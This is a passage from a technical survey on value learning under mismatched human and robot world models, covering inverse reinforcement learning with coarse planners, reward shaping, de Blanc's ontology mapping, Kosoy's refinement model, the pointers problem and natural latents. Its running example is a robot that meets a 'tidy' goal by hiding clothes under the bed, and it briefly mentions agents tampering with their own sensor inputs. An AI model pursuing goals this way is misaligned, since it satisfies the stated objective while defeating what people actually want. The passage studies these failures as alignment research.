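Both methods assume that the person and the robot have the same states and disagree only about the transitions. Mechergui and Sreedharan say that their method still works if a map sends the robot's states onto the person's, as a state map φ does. Their expectations already apply to sets of states, so an expectation about a coarse state becomes one about its block. The robot must avoid every fine state in the block to avoid the coarse state, but can enter any of them to visit it. We can extend bottlenecks similarly by requiring every path to pass through the block.

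The person's model doesn't have to be right for this to work, because the robot needs to know only what the person believes. This helps when the partition isn't stable, since no coarse table could then be right. But the disagreement is harder to explain. The robot can't just tell the person which probability is wrong, as it could with shared states, and has to explain that what they think of as one situation is really two.

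The coarse model loses all differences between states in the same block. In Case A the person expects the robot to make the room tidy, and the robot does so by hiding the clothes. Because this matches the expectation, no conflict prompts the robot to ask a question, and a question about Tidy wouldn't reveal the problem anyway. The robot could ask about Hidden instead, but then it would have to explain a distinction that the person has never made. The tourist could have the same problem. If φ maps the metro station under the main square to "city centre", a train that stops there passes through the required block, but the tourist arrives at the museum without having seen the centre above ground.

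## Inferring a reward from someone who plans coarsely

A robot that can't rely on what people tell it may still be able to learn from their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from a person's behaviour, usually by assuming that the person acts optimally or nearly optimally in an environment whose transition probabilities the learner knows. Researchers hope that a reward, unlike a record of actions, will also apply in situations where nobody has shown the robot what to do.

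### Missing distinctions that look like preferences

In Case B, where hidden mess soon comes back, a person who thinks only in terms of Tidy and Untidy hides the clothes. A robot watching the person sees all three fine states and knows that the mess will come back. If it assumes the person knows this too, it has to find a reward that makes hiding the clothes worthwhile anyway.

Suppose each step is worth 0 in an untidy room, p > 0 in Put away, and h in Hidden. In the fine model, always hiding things yields 6.21h and always putting them away yields 7.03p, so hiding is optimal only if h is at least 1.13p. The robot therefore infers that the person values a mess under the bed at least 13 per cent more than real order, when the person doesn't distinguish between the two. This mistake can matter when circumstances change, for example if the robot gets a gripper that never fails. Putting things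 away then yields 8.26p, so anyone who values the two states equally would want the robot to do that, but a robot that has inferred an h above 1.33p will keep hiding things.

Case A, where hidden mess lasts as long as real order, is worse. Hiding is optimal there whenever h is at least 0.85p. The true values are h = −3 and p = 1, so the robot rules them out, and every further demonstration seems to confirm its mistake.

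The robot can do better by allowing for people who overlook the distinction. Suppose that in Case B it starts with two equally likely candidate rewards. Real order is worth 1 in both, but hidden mess is worth 1 in the first and 1.5 in the second. Someone who sees the distinction hides things only under the second reward, while someone who overlooks it hides them under either. If the robot thinks that everyone sees the distinction, watching someone hide the clothes raises the probability of the second reward from 50 to 100 per cent. If it thinks that half of all people overlook the distinction, the probability rises to 67 per cent, and if it thinks that 90 per cent do, to only 53 per cent.

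### Inferring the construal along with the reward

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, turn this correction into a general method. It uses construals, which is Ho and colleagues' term for the simplified pictures of a task that people plan with. Let ζ be the observed sequence of states and actions, and T̃ the transition probabilities the person plans with. Standard IRL fixes T̃ at the true probabilities and infers only the reward R. Rane and colleagues infer both:

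P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃).

P(ζ | R, T̃) is a product over the observed steps. Each factor is the probability that a slightly noisy planner who believed T̃ and wanted R would have taken the action observed at that step.

In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't know the building is unlocked, she goes to the restaurant, and an observer who overlooks her ignorance concludes that she prefers the restaurant.

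Rane and colleagues simulated this on three grids, each with a pink goal, a yellow goal and three-by-three blocks of blue squares. Dark blue squares are impassable, but some blocks contain a light blue notch that a walker can pass through. Each simulated walker either knows about the notches or treats every block as a solid obstacle, and prefers either the pink goal or the yellow one. Each of the four resulting kinds of walker crosses all three grids.

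The preference is hard to infer when the walker prefers pink but doesn't understand notches. This walker can reach the pink goal without a notch in only one of the three grids, so it goes to yellow in the other two. Reward-only inference therefore assigns high probability to yellow being worth more. Joint inference recovers the correct preference because it can attribute the two trips to yellow to the missing concept, leaving a preference for pink as the only explanation for the third trip. When the walker understands notches, the two methods do about equally well.

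Rane and colleagues then showed the same walks to 100 people and asked whether each walker knew about the notches and preferred the pink goal.

| Simulated walker | Participants who inferred the preference correctly |
|---|---|
| Understands notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Understands notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Doesn't understand notches, prefers pink | 70% |
| Doesn't understand notches, prefers yellow | 98% |

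The participants' answers about preferences had a correlation of 0.97 with joint inference and 0.76 with reward-only inference. Each correlation is calculated from four points, and the hard case accounts for most of the difference. The 70 per cent is stronger evidence, since it is well above chance. But the instructions told participants that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches, and that everyone picks their preferred goal if they think they can reach it. So the experiment shows that people can use a missing concept to explain behaviour when someone has pointed it out, but it doesn't test whether they would have thought of it themselves.

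To bound the harm from ignoring construals, Rane and colleagues cite a result by Viano and colleagues (2021) that limits the difference in value between the policies the two kinds of inference produce. This bound has the same form as the approximate-homomorphism bound and is just as loose, at 72 in Case B.

In the notches example, a walker who ignores notches still distinguishes pink from yellow, so their behaviour contains evidence about which they prefer. But in the tidy room, a person who doesn't distinguish Hidden from Put away never acts on that difference. Joint inference prevents the robot from reading a preference between the two into their behaviour, but it can't recover the −3.

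It could even make the robot underestimate how much the person would mind. According to Ho and colleagues' theory, people tend to keep the distinctions that are worth the effort. Suppose the effort of telling Hidden from Put away is equivalent to losing 1 unit of return. The distinction is then worth making in Case A, where it would raise the person's return by almost 32, but not in Case B, where it would raise it by only 0.82. A robot that assumed people choose their construals well would therefore take the person's failure to make the distinction as a sign that they don't much mind hidden mess, even though they may never have looked under the bed.

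### Later tests

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) allows for such habits. In its model, the probability that someone uses a given construal depends on its value, on the number of objects it includes, and on a separate bias. For instance, a person who learned to drive in southern California may tend to ignore ice.

Banerjee and colleagues tested standard IRL on a grid where a simulated car earns 100 for reaching its goal, loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, and slips sideways on ice with probability 0.4. The driver was biased to ignore ice. They fitted IRL to 100 of the driver's trips, starting from the true reward and adding bonuses for driving on ice, with a separate one for ice between cones. They also fitted the discount factor and the amount of randomness. The fitted driver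 still matched the original poorly. The original used the two ice patches between the cones about equally often, while the fitted driver mostly used the first, moved more erratically and sometimes missed the goal. A wrong assumption about what someone notices can therefore lead to wrong predictions of their behaviour as well as a wrong inferred reward, though a more flexible reward might have fitted better.

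When Banerjee and colleagues took the reward as known and inferred the biases instead, they recovered the biases about ice and cones well. The bias about parked cars was harder to recover because the penalty for hitting one is so large that it outweighs the bias. In ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving was enough to recover three biases. They inferred biases only for simulated drivers, and in none of the tests did they infer the reward and the biases together.

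*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) models human data with a limited planning depth that varies with the state, instead of assuming that people plan all the way ahead. The model imitated the participants more closely, but the inferred reward was consistent with the one from a standard method. A better model of someone's planning therefore doesn't always change the conclusion about what they want.

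Another approach is to infer rewards without modelling how the person plans. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) treats actions as evidence of a person's goals, without assuming the actions are optimal, and learns from examples how the two are related. With enough data, this gives the best possible inferences for any fixed class of behaviour, even if nobody can describe that class. A robot could learn, for example, that when people hide clothes, they often don't prefer them hidden. But the training examples need rewards that distinguish the fine states, and a coarse planner can't supply those.

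### Human and robot feature maps

Rane and colleagues could list the possible construals because they had designed the grids. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem. The person and the robot sense the same states differently, so the person receives observations o_H and the robot receives o_R. A feature map f_H turns the person's observations into the features they use to judge a task, and f_R does the same for the robot. The person's demonstrations and corrections reflect a reward defined on f_H, but the robot interprets that reward as if it were defined on f_R. If the two maps don't match, the robot may learn the wrong reward.

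Bobu and colleagues set four requirements for the robot's features. They should capture everything relevant to the person's true objective, leave out what is irrelevant, make the person's features easy to recover, and be explainable. The first three lead to a score for the robot's map:

−min over F of Σ ‖F f_R(o_R) − f_H(o_H)‖² − λ × (number of robot features).

The sum runs over all sequences of states, F is a linear transformation, and λ sets the penalty for extra features. F is linear because a person would have to provide a great many labels before the robot could learn a complicated translation.

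In the tidy room, the person's map has a single feature, which is 1 if the floor is clear and 0 otherwise. A robot with one feature for each fine state can recover it exactly by adding its features for Put away and Hidden, so its error is zero and its penalty is 3λ. A robot whose only feature is whether the floor is clear also has zero error, but its penalty is λ, so it scores higher even though, in Case A, it discards the distinction that matters most to the person. Bobu and colleagues' first requirement would rule this out because it refers to the person's true objective, but the formula uses the person's current features instead.

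Bobu and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers on robot learning and found few that measured this kind of match. In one comparison, features that a person had taught the robot one at a time produced a third as much error as raw observations, but the advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy.

### Shaping terms that don't survive lifting

Suppose the robot knows exactly which coarse model the person plans in. It interprets their actions in that model, infers a coarse reward and lifts it to the fine model. This avoids mistaking a missing distinction for a preference, but the inferred reward is still not unique. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each move, doesn't change which policies are optimal. Skalse and Abate show that shaping doesn't change the behaviour of two standard kinds of noisy planner either.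 The robot may therefore infer the person's reward plus a shaping term, and it couldn't detect the addition from the person's behaviour.

If the learner attaches rewards to states and actions, it has to average the shaping term over the next states, using the person's probabilities:

R̄′(x, a) = R̄(x) + γ Σ P̄(y | x, a) Φ(y) − Φ(x), summing over all blocks y.

This is harmless in the person's model. But to be harmless in the fine model, the average would have to use the fine probabilities P(y | s, a). Lifting R̄′ therefore leaves a remainder in each fine state:

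γ Σ [P̄(y | φ(s), a) − P(y | s, a)] Φ(y).

The remainder vanishes for every Φ only if the partition is stable and the person's probabilities are correct.

In Case B, let Φ(Tidy) = K and Φ(Untidy) = 0. The person thinks that hidden mess lasts with probability 0.9, but the true probability is 0.5, so the remainder is 0.9 × 0.4 × K = 0.36K for every step in Hidden. The remainder is zero in the other two states, where the person's probabilities are right. The genuine part of the shaping sums to zero for a robot that starts in an untidy room. A robot that always hides things spends 6.21 discounted steps in Hidden, so its return is 6.21 + 2.23K. This is more than the 7.03 for putting things away when K is above about 0.37.

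| K | Remainder per step in Hidden | Always hide | Always put away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.21 | 7.03 |
| 0.37 | 0.13 | 7.03 | 7.03 |
| 0.92 | 0.33 | 8.26 | 7.03 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 10.68 | 7.03 |

K = 0.92 could easily arise in practice, because it is the difference between the optimal values of Tidy and Untidy in the person's model. If Φ equals those optimal values, the shaped reward is 0 for every action that the person considers best and negative for any other, which here means −0.41 for each attempt to put things away. This reward explains the person's behaviour perfectly without any need to look ahead. A robot that maximises this reward after lifting carries out the coarse plan, whatever its own model shows about hidden mess. Its return of 8.26 is exactly the person's forecast for hiding, because the remainder makes up for the forecast's error at every step.

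*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the same failure when the environment changes. If every action has only one possible result, the shaping term depends on where the action leads. When the action later leads somewhere else, the old term stays in the reward and no longer cancels. Lifting has this effect even if the environment stays the same, because the person's model and the robot's predict different results for the same action.

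One remedy is to recompute the average. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) writes the shaping term as a function of the transition probabilities, so that the term leaves the best policy unchanged whatever those probabilities are. To use this after lifting, the robot would have to know which part of the inferred reward is shaping, and it can't learn that from the person's behaviour in one room.

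Attaching rewards to moves between blocks removes the need for an average. The lifted term γΦ(φ(s′)) − Φ(φ(s)) is then shaping in the fine model too, and cancels along every path. But rewards on moves can also be redistributed over next states. Suppose the learner adds 0.45 whenever a tidy room becomes untidy and subtracts 0.05 whenever it stays tidy. These changes average to zero in the person's model, where a tidy room stays tidy with probability 0.9. In Hidden, where the true probability is 0.5, they add an average of 0.2 a step, enough to raise the return from hiding to 7.45.

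The learner can also restrict the reward to coarse states. This works in Case B because the person's reward depends on the state alone. Under this restriction, the person's plan shows only that Tidy is worth more than Untidy, and any such reward, once lifted, leads the robot to put things away. If the person also cared about how the robot tidied, the restriction would exclude their true reward.

### When an inferred reward transfers

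Skalse and Abate prove a general result of this kind for the standard models of behaviour. A reward inferred under one set of transition probabilities isn't guaranteed to have the right optimal policies under another, however similar the two sets are. The rewards that fit the behaviour can be as far apart in the new environment as any two rewards can be, by a measure tied to the worst-case loss.

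Their example is a slippery grid on which an agent that steps right is equally likely to land directly to the right, diagonally up to the right, or diagonally down to the right. One reward gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Both rewards have the opposite signs for moves to the left. On the slippery grid, stepping right yields an average of 1 under either reward. If the grid stops being slippery, an agent maximizing the first reward steps right, while an agent maximizing the second steps left.

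The theorem covers every reward that fits the behaviour, including those with enormous additions. A learner that prefers small or simple rewards may do much better, as happens in Case B when K is below 0.37. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a condition under which a reward inferred from a single expert still transfers when the transition probabilities change slightly. It gives another under which two or more experts with the same reward, acting in sufficiently different environments, are enough for transfer to any environment. This extends work by Rolland and colleagues (2022), who assumed the learner knew each expert's policy exactly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that linearly independent transition matrices can guarantee transfer even if the reward is not fully identified.

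Suppose a person who plans coarsely is in a second room, where they know that hiding things also succeeds only half the time. Both actions then have the same result in their model, so if they want only tidiness and plan with slight noise, they choose each equally often. The shaped reward with K = 0.92 favours hiding by 0.41, so it predicts that they will usually hide things. If they don't, the robot can reject that reward, and the same test rules out every other K except zero.

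The test depends on what the person believes. If they think hiding still always works, they will keep favouring it, and the robot will take this as evidence for the wrong reward.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments for demonstrations. Their algorithm first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn until its estimate of the reward is reliable. It then picks the environment where the best behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After n rounds, the loss in the worst of these environments is roughly proportional to 1/n, regardless of the number of environments. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than its competitors to learn an equally transferable reward.

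The guarantee assumes that the expert plans optimally in every environment, apart from a known amount of noise. If the expert doesn't, Villin and colleagues add an error term to the guarantee that is proportional to the expert's loss. For someone who plans coarsely, that loss is 0.82 in Case B and almost 32 in Case A, and further demonstrations don't reduce it.

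## Finding the map between the two models

So far we have assumed that we know the state map φ. It was easy to write down for the tidy room because the robot's states have names like Hidden, and anyone can tell from the name whether a state counts as tidy. A learned model's states may be unnamed, long lists of numbers that mean nothing to the person, and somebody has to work out which of them count as tidy before the robot can lift the reward.

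### De Blanc's method

In de Blanc's version of the problem, an agent replaces its own model. In one of his examples, an agent has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum mechanics, its new model may not contain atoms, in which case the goal no longer refers to anything. An agent could avoid this by having goals only about its own sensory inputs, since those stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and an agent that cares only about its inputs may tamper with whatever produces them.

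De Blanc's method applies to finite state models whose states the agent can't directly observe. When the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the previous state and the action. The new state determines the probability of each sensor reading. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ lists the transition probabilities, with one column per starting state. Another matrix, A, lists the probabilities of the sensor readings in each state. The old model has matrices T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁. Both models use the same actions and sensor readings, which he treats as fixed by the agent's body.

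He sets three requirements for φ:

- It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone has labelled the states.
- If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical apart from those labels, φ should match their states one to one and preserve the structure.
- If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly do so.

Unlike the state maps used so far, de Blanc's φ is stochastic, sending each new state to a probability distribution over old states. He also fits a map in the other direction, which we call ψ. He writes it as φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse. With both maps, the agent can use either model to simulate the other. To predict the effect of action x in the new model, it translates its state into the old model with φ, applies T₀ˣ, and translates the result back with ψ. If the maps are good, ψT₀ˣφ is close to T₁ˣ. The old model's sensor predictions, A₀φ, should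 also be close to A₁, and both approximations should hold with the models exchanged.

De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q). It is zero when q equals p, and it grows as q gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under p. He adds up the divergences of the columns and looks for the φ and ψ that minimise

Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ), with both sums over actions x.

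(His printed formula has an extra matrix in each sensor term, which makes the dimensions clash. The version here follows his description in words.)

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, stays put if it walks into an end wall, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. He finds it most plausible that the agent should still go to the right end, but allows that it might stop one step short, since the corridor is longer than it thought.

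He fitted the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. The search reached several local optima. The best of ten runs gave the φ below, where each column shows how one new place divides among the old ones.

| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
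| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Resulting utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The utility of a new place is the average of the old utilities, weighted by the probabilities in its column. The right end gets 1 and every other place gets 0, as intended. If the goal had been to stand at old place 3, new place 4 would have a utility of 1 and new place 3 a utility of 0.496.

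In the other direction, ψ sends each end to itself. Old place 2 goes mostly to new place 2 (0.715) and partly to new place 3 (0.270), and old place 3 goes mostly to new place 4 (0.715) and partly to new place 3 (0.283).

De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the two ends. The inner places of the old corridor return to themselves with probability about 0.85, but the new middle place does so with probability only 0.28. Predictions are also poor in the middle. Stepping right from new place 2 leads to new place 3, but a prediction made through the old model gives place 3 a probability of 0.28 and puts most of the rest on new place 4. The utility is still correct because it depends only on the right end, which both the sensors and the actions identify.

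The old corridor is one step too short, so no map that matches the ends could make the old model's forecasts correct. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends at the right end and γ is 0.9, the old model predicts a return of 7.29 from the left end, but the agent gets 6.56. So value preservation fails, but plan preservation still holds because walking right is optimal in both models.

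De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't tractable for large models. It doesn't cover continuous models, time steps of different lengths, or agents whose sensors or motors change. He also wonders whether to keep the distinction between uncertainty about which model is right and uncertainty about which state the world is in. Without that distinction, a programmer could specify one large model and give utilities for only some of its states, leaving the agent to extend them to the rest. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their view of the world changes.

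### Structure can leave the map undetermined

De Blanc assumes that the two models share their actions and sensor readings. This is reasonable when one agent revises its own model, but less so when the models belong to a person and a robot with different bodies. Suppose the corridor's sensors show only whether the agent is at an end, and the map may rename actions, as an MDP homomorphism can. Reflecting the corridor then preserves all of its structure, so two maps fit equally well, and one of them rewards the robot for standing at the wrong end.

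The map can be ambiguous even when the two models share actions and sensor readings. Suppose that in the person's model, someone tosses a coin in a sealed box. It lands heads or tails with equal probability and stays that way for ever, and nothing outside the box depends on the result. The person gives heads a reward of 1 and tails a reward of 0. The robot's model has the same structure, with states X and Y for the two results. Matching X with heads and Y with tails is an isomorphism, and so is matching them the other way round. Both maps meet de Blanc's requirements and reduce his divergence to zero, but the reward of 1 goes to X under the first map and to Y under the second.

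This makes no difference while the box stays sealed. X and Y are then equally likely whatever the robot does, so both lifted rewards give every policy the same expected return. But if the robot has a camera inside the box and a lever that turns the coin over, it can choose between X and Y, and the structure of the person's model doesn't show which one the person wants.

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a similar problem for a learning agent. Two states look identical to the agent but have different rewards, and two hypotheses about the environment call for different actions. The agent can never find out by experimenting which hypothesis is right.

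Kosoy's remedy attaches rewards to instrumental states, which are defined entirely by the observations that would follow from the agent's possible actions. Such a reward applies in every model, so nobody has to find a map. As long as the box is sealed, X and Y are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward.

If an uncertain state is indistinguishable from a random choice between two definite ones, as with the boxes that might spring open, its reward must also be the average of theirs. Kosoy proves that the continuous rewards that meet this condition are exactly those that some experiment can estimate without bias. She sees no reason why de Blanc's φ should produce such a reward.

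### The pointers problem

Instrumental rewards can't express everything that people seem to want. Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values depend mostly on latent variables, the quantities in a person's model of the world that the person infers but doesn't observe. These include trees and other people's happiness. People also care about the true values of these variables. For example, they want their friends to be happy, not just to look happy.

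In a later note on the same post, Wentworth imagines paying someone to engrave a name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. The buyer would care whether the name was on the plaque, even though they might never find out. Once the spacecraft is out of reach, the outcomes with and without the name are the same instrumental state, so they would have the same reward under Kosoy's condition.

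Wentworth models the person as an ideal Bayesian who has a causal network of variables and picks the action with the highest expected utility. The utility depends on the true values of the latent variables, though the person chooses using only their estimates of them. If the utility is a sum of terms f(Xᵢ) over many variables and a decision affects only X₃, the person can decide by comparing values of f(X₃) without calculating the total. People can therefore care about the happiness of a stranger they will never affect without their behaviour revealing it.

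Suppose an AI tries to learn what people value by showing them pictures from possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. They will rank a world low if its pictures show mass graves, but they may not notice a massacre that the news doesn't cover. The AI could conclude that they prefer massacres to go unreported. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead doesn't solve the problem, because they can't predict all the consequences. Some actions may not fit into their model of the world, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a premodern one.

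The pointers problem is to find which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to say what "correspond" means. Wentworth took the name from earlier posts by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. An AI may need a better model than the person's to predict well, but the person's utility may be undefined in that model. Wentworth thinks that some latent variables have counterparts. For example, the concept of a tree refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien could notice that studying one tree helps to predict others.

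In the tidy room example, it is hard to say what "Tidy" refers to. Suppose the person believes that the robot's quickest action, labelled "quick clean", puts everything in its place, when it actually pushes everything under the bed. φ should send Hidden to Tidy if "tidy" means that the floor is clear, but to Untidy if it means that everything is in its place.

In Case A, where hidden mess lasts as long as real order, only one map preserves the transitions. Quick clean always leads from Untidy to Tidy in the person's model and from Untidy to Hidden in the robot's model, so the map must send Hidden to Tidy.

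| Where φ sends Hidden | Does φ preserve the person's transitions? | Robot's plan | True worth from Untidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | Yes | Hide | −24.8 |
| Untidy | No | Put away | 7.03 |

Only one map preserves structure here, and it is the wrong one for someone who wants the clothes in their place. It makes the person's belief about quick clean true by changing the meaning of "tidy". A better fit between the models therefore doesn't guarantee a better translation, since a person's beliefs about the things they value may be false.

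### Kosoy's refinement model

In a review of *The Pointers Problem*, Kosoy replies that Wentworth's dilemma overlooks that people learn. A person's model is better seen as a prior, a probability distribution over many hypotheses about the world, and the reward must make sense under each of them. Kosoy builds such a prior in three steps.

1. Start with a coarse model that has a reward for each state but imprecise transitions. For each state and action, it specifies a set of possible probability distributions over next states and observations, instead of a single distribution.
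2. Admit a more detailed model as a hypothesis only if it comes with an interpretation map ι, which sends its states to coarse states and preserves the structure. The map must send the initial state to the coarse initial state, and the transitions must agree with the coarse model.
3. Give each detailed state the reward of the coarse state it maps to, r∘ι.

Kosoy expresses agreement between the transitions as a commuting diagram, in which interpreting and then taking a step gives the same result as taking a step and then interpreting. The detailed models may have exact probabilities, while the coarse model allows a set of them, so the results count as the same when the interpreted probabilities fall within that set.

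In Case B, where hidden mess soon comes back, the robot's model fits a coarse model in which tidy rooms stay tidy with a probability anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, but not one in which that probability is fixed at 0.9. Under the coarse model that fits, the predicted return is between 6.21 and 8.26 for always hiding things, and between 4.50 and 7.03 for always putting them away. These ranges overlap, so the coarse model alone doesn't show which plan is better. But the robot needs the coarse model only to give the reward a meaning. It plans with its detailed hypothesis, under which putting things away is better.

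If every set contains a single distribution, ι becomes an MDP homomorphism that keeps the action names the same, with observations added. The partition must then be stable, and the person's probabilities must be correct. Any lifted reward automatically satisfies the reward condition. Wider sets allow more hypotheses but make the coarse model's forecasts vaguer.

Kosoy says the coarse model must be imprecise for the agent to learn anything worthwhile. If its probabilities were exact, all the hypotheses would make the same predictions about coarse states and observations, so no experience could change the agent's view of which actions lead to reward. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, Kosoy gives a more general reason for using imprecise hypotheses. The world is too complex for any of a learner's hypotheses to describe it fully, but nearly all reinforcement learning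 theory assumes that one of them is true.

The coin in the sealed box remains ambiguous. X means heads under one hypothesis, and Y does under another. If the prior gives them equal weight, both sides have an expected reward of 0.5, so a robot with the camera and lever has no reason to turn the coin over. This is better than choosing a map arbitrarily, but the robot never learns what the person wants. Kosoy leaves open what guarantees a learner could have when no observation can distinguish the hypotheses.

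The construction also doesn't correct the map in Case A as long as the person is certain that quick clean leads to Tidy. The coarse model could admit the other map only if it allowed that quick clean might fail and that an untidy room might have a clear floor. Being less certain about these facts would also leave the person's words more open to interpretation, because both interpretations could then be in the prior, and their weights would matter.

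Kosoy follows Demski in wanting an AI that receives the person's reward to use the person's prior as well, so that the person would consider it rational to run the AI. But if the person already acts almost optimally given that prior, it isn't obvious how an AI with the same prior could do better. Kosoy answers that the AI has different means of acting and observing, which can include a programmable computer that gives it access to a richer set of hypotheses.

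### Natural latents

Kosoy's construction starts from the person's model and restricts the robot's hypotheses to fit it. One can also ask which of the person's concepts would have a counterpart in the robot's model no matter how the robot was built. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, answer this for two agents who make the same predictions about some observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable must satisfy mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known. For example, two batches of rolls of the same biased die are related only through the bias, so they are independent for anyone who knows it.

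A latent variable satisfies redundancy if each observable alone determines it, so that it equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The colour of a bicycle is redundant over small patches of a photograph if each patch shows it. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Measuring one chunk of the gas gives a good estimate of the temperature everywhere, and the detailed states of distant chunks are nearly independent given the temperature.

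The translation theorem states that if the person's latent variable is natural, it is a function of any latent variable of the robot's that satisfies mediation. The proof is short for two observables, X₁ and X₂. Fixing the robot's variable makes them independent. The person's variable equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), so these two quantities are independent but always equal, which is possible only if they are constant. Each value of the robot's variable therefore determines the person's.

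A translation is guaranteed only if the person's variable meets the redundancy condition, which requires it to be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. The robot could use X₁ itself as its latent variable, because once X₁ is known it has no variation left to share with X₂. It could also use X₂ for the same reason, so the person's variable must be a function of either one. If both agents have natural latents over the same observables, each latent is a function of the other.

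In the tidy room, let X₁ be what the person sees of the floor near the window and X₂ what they see near the door. Suppose the two areas are always either both clear or both covered in clothes, and which clothes lie in one area is unrelated to which lie in the other. Tidy or Untidy is then a natural latent, because the person can tell which it is from either area, and the two areas are otherwise independent. The theorem guarantees that a robot whose latent states are Put away, Hidden and Untidy has a map φ from its states to the person's. To find φ(s), the robot only needs to work out how the floor near the window looks in state s. In Hidden the floor is clear, so φ sends Hidden to Tidy.

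A person who cares about what is under the bed has no such guarantee, since neither part of the floor shows it. Someone who cares how the coin in the sealed box landed has no guarantee either, because no observable reveals it. People can care a great deal about a concept that leaves no redundant evidence, and the theorem provides no translation for such a concept.

### How much error the theorem tolerates

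Exact natural latents are rare because they exist only when every observable determines the same quantity and the observables are independent once that quantity is known. Wentworth and Lorell therefore allow approximation, measured by entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. In the approximate version, each observable leaves at most a few bits of uncertainty about the person's variable, so the robot's variable must also leave little uncertainty about it.

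In their worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median result (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so mediation is exact. The two medians almost always match, and seeing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most twice that much uncertainty about the median, or about 0.12 bits.

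How an agent divides its observations affects the bound, because the error grows with the number of observables. For 1,000 rolls of a die with unknown bias, treating each roll as a separate observable gives a poor bound. Dividing the rolls into two batches of 500 is likely to give a much better one, since each batch is enough to estimate the bias well.

An error that is small in bits can still lead to a bad result. Suppose the person wants the clothes put away, and only one clear floor in a thousand currently has a mess under the bed. Knowing that the floor is clear then leaves only 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the clothes are in their place, so a robot whose model records only whether the floor is clear has almost all the information the person wants. But if the robot plans with that model and hides the clothes under the bed every time, every clear floor will have a mess under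 the bed. The entropy is an average over the situations that used to occur, so it has the same weakness as a reward averaged with the weights of a familiar policy.

The theorem doesn't involve rewards or actions. It shows that one concept is a function of another, but not that anyone values the concept, that it helps predict the results of actions, or that planning with it gives a good policy. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that agents who want to communicate still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents.

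Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is another attempt to explain how different agents can arrive at the same concepts. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) compares the theory's goals and methods to those of natural latents. According to *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), both theories assume that the agents agree on a few variables, such as scientific instrument readings, and try to show that under further assumptions they will also share many abstract concepts. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) builds on Eisenstat's objectivity theorem and investigates versions of the theory that use almost perfect condensation or algorithmic information.

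### Ghosts and other missing counterparts

Wentworth's hardest example is a person who wants ghosts to be truly happy. If there are no ghosts, nothing in an accurate model corresponds to the ghosts' happiness. People can also have a concept of a perpetual motion machine, though such a machine is probably impossible.

In the simplest case, the person's model includes a world without ghosts and assigns it a reward, which the robot can use. In Kosoy's construction, this requires the coarse model to have a state for "no ghosts". If its only states are "ghosts happy" and "ghosts unhappy", every hypothesis has to map a ghostless world to one of them, so the lifted reward is well defined but arbitrary.

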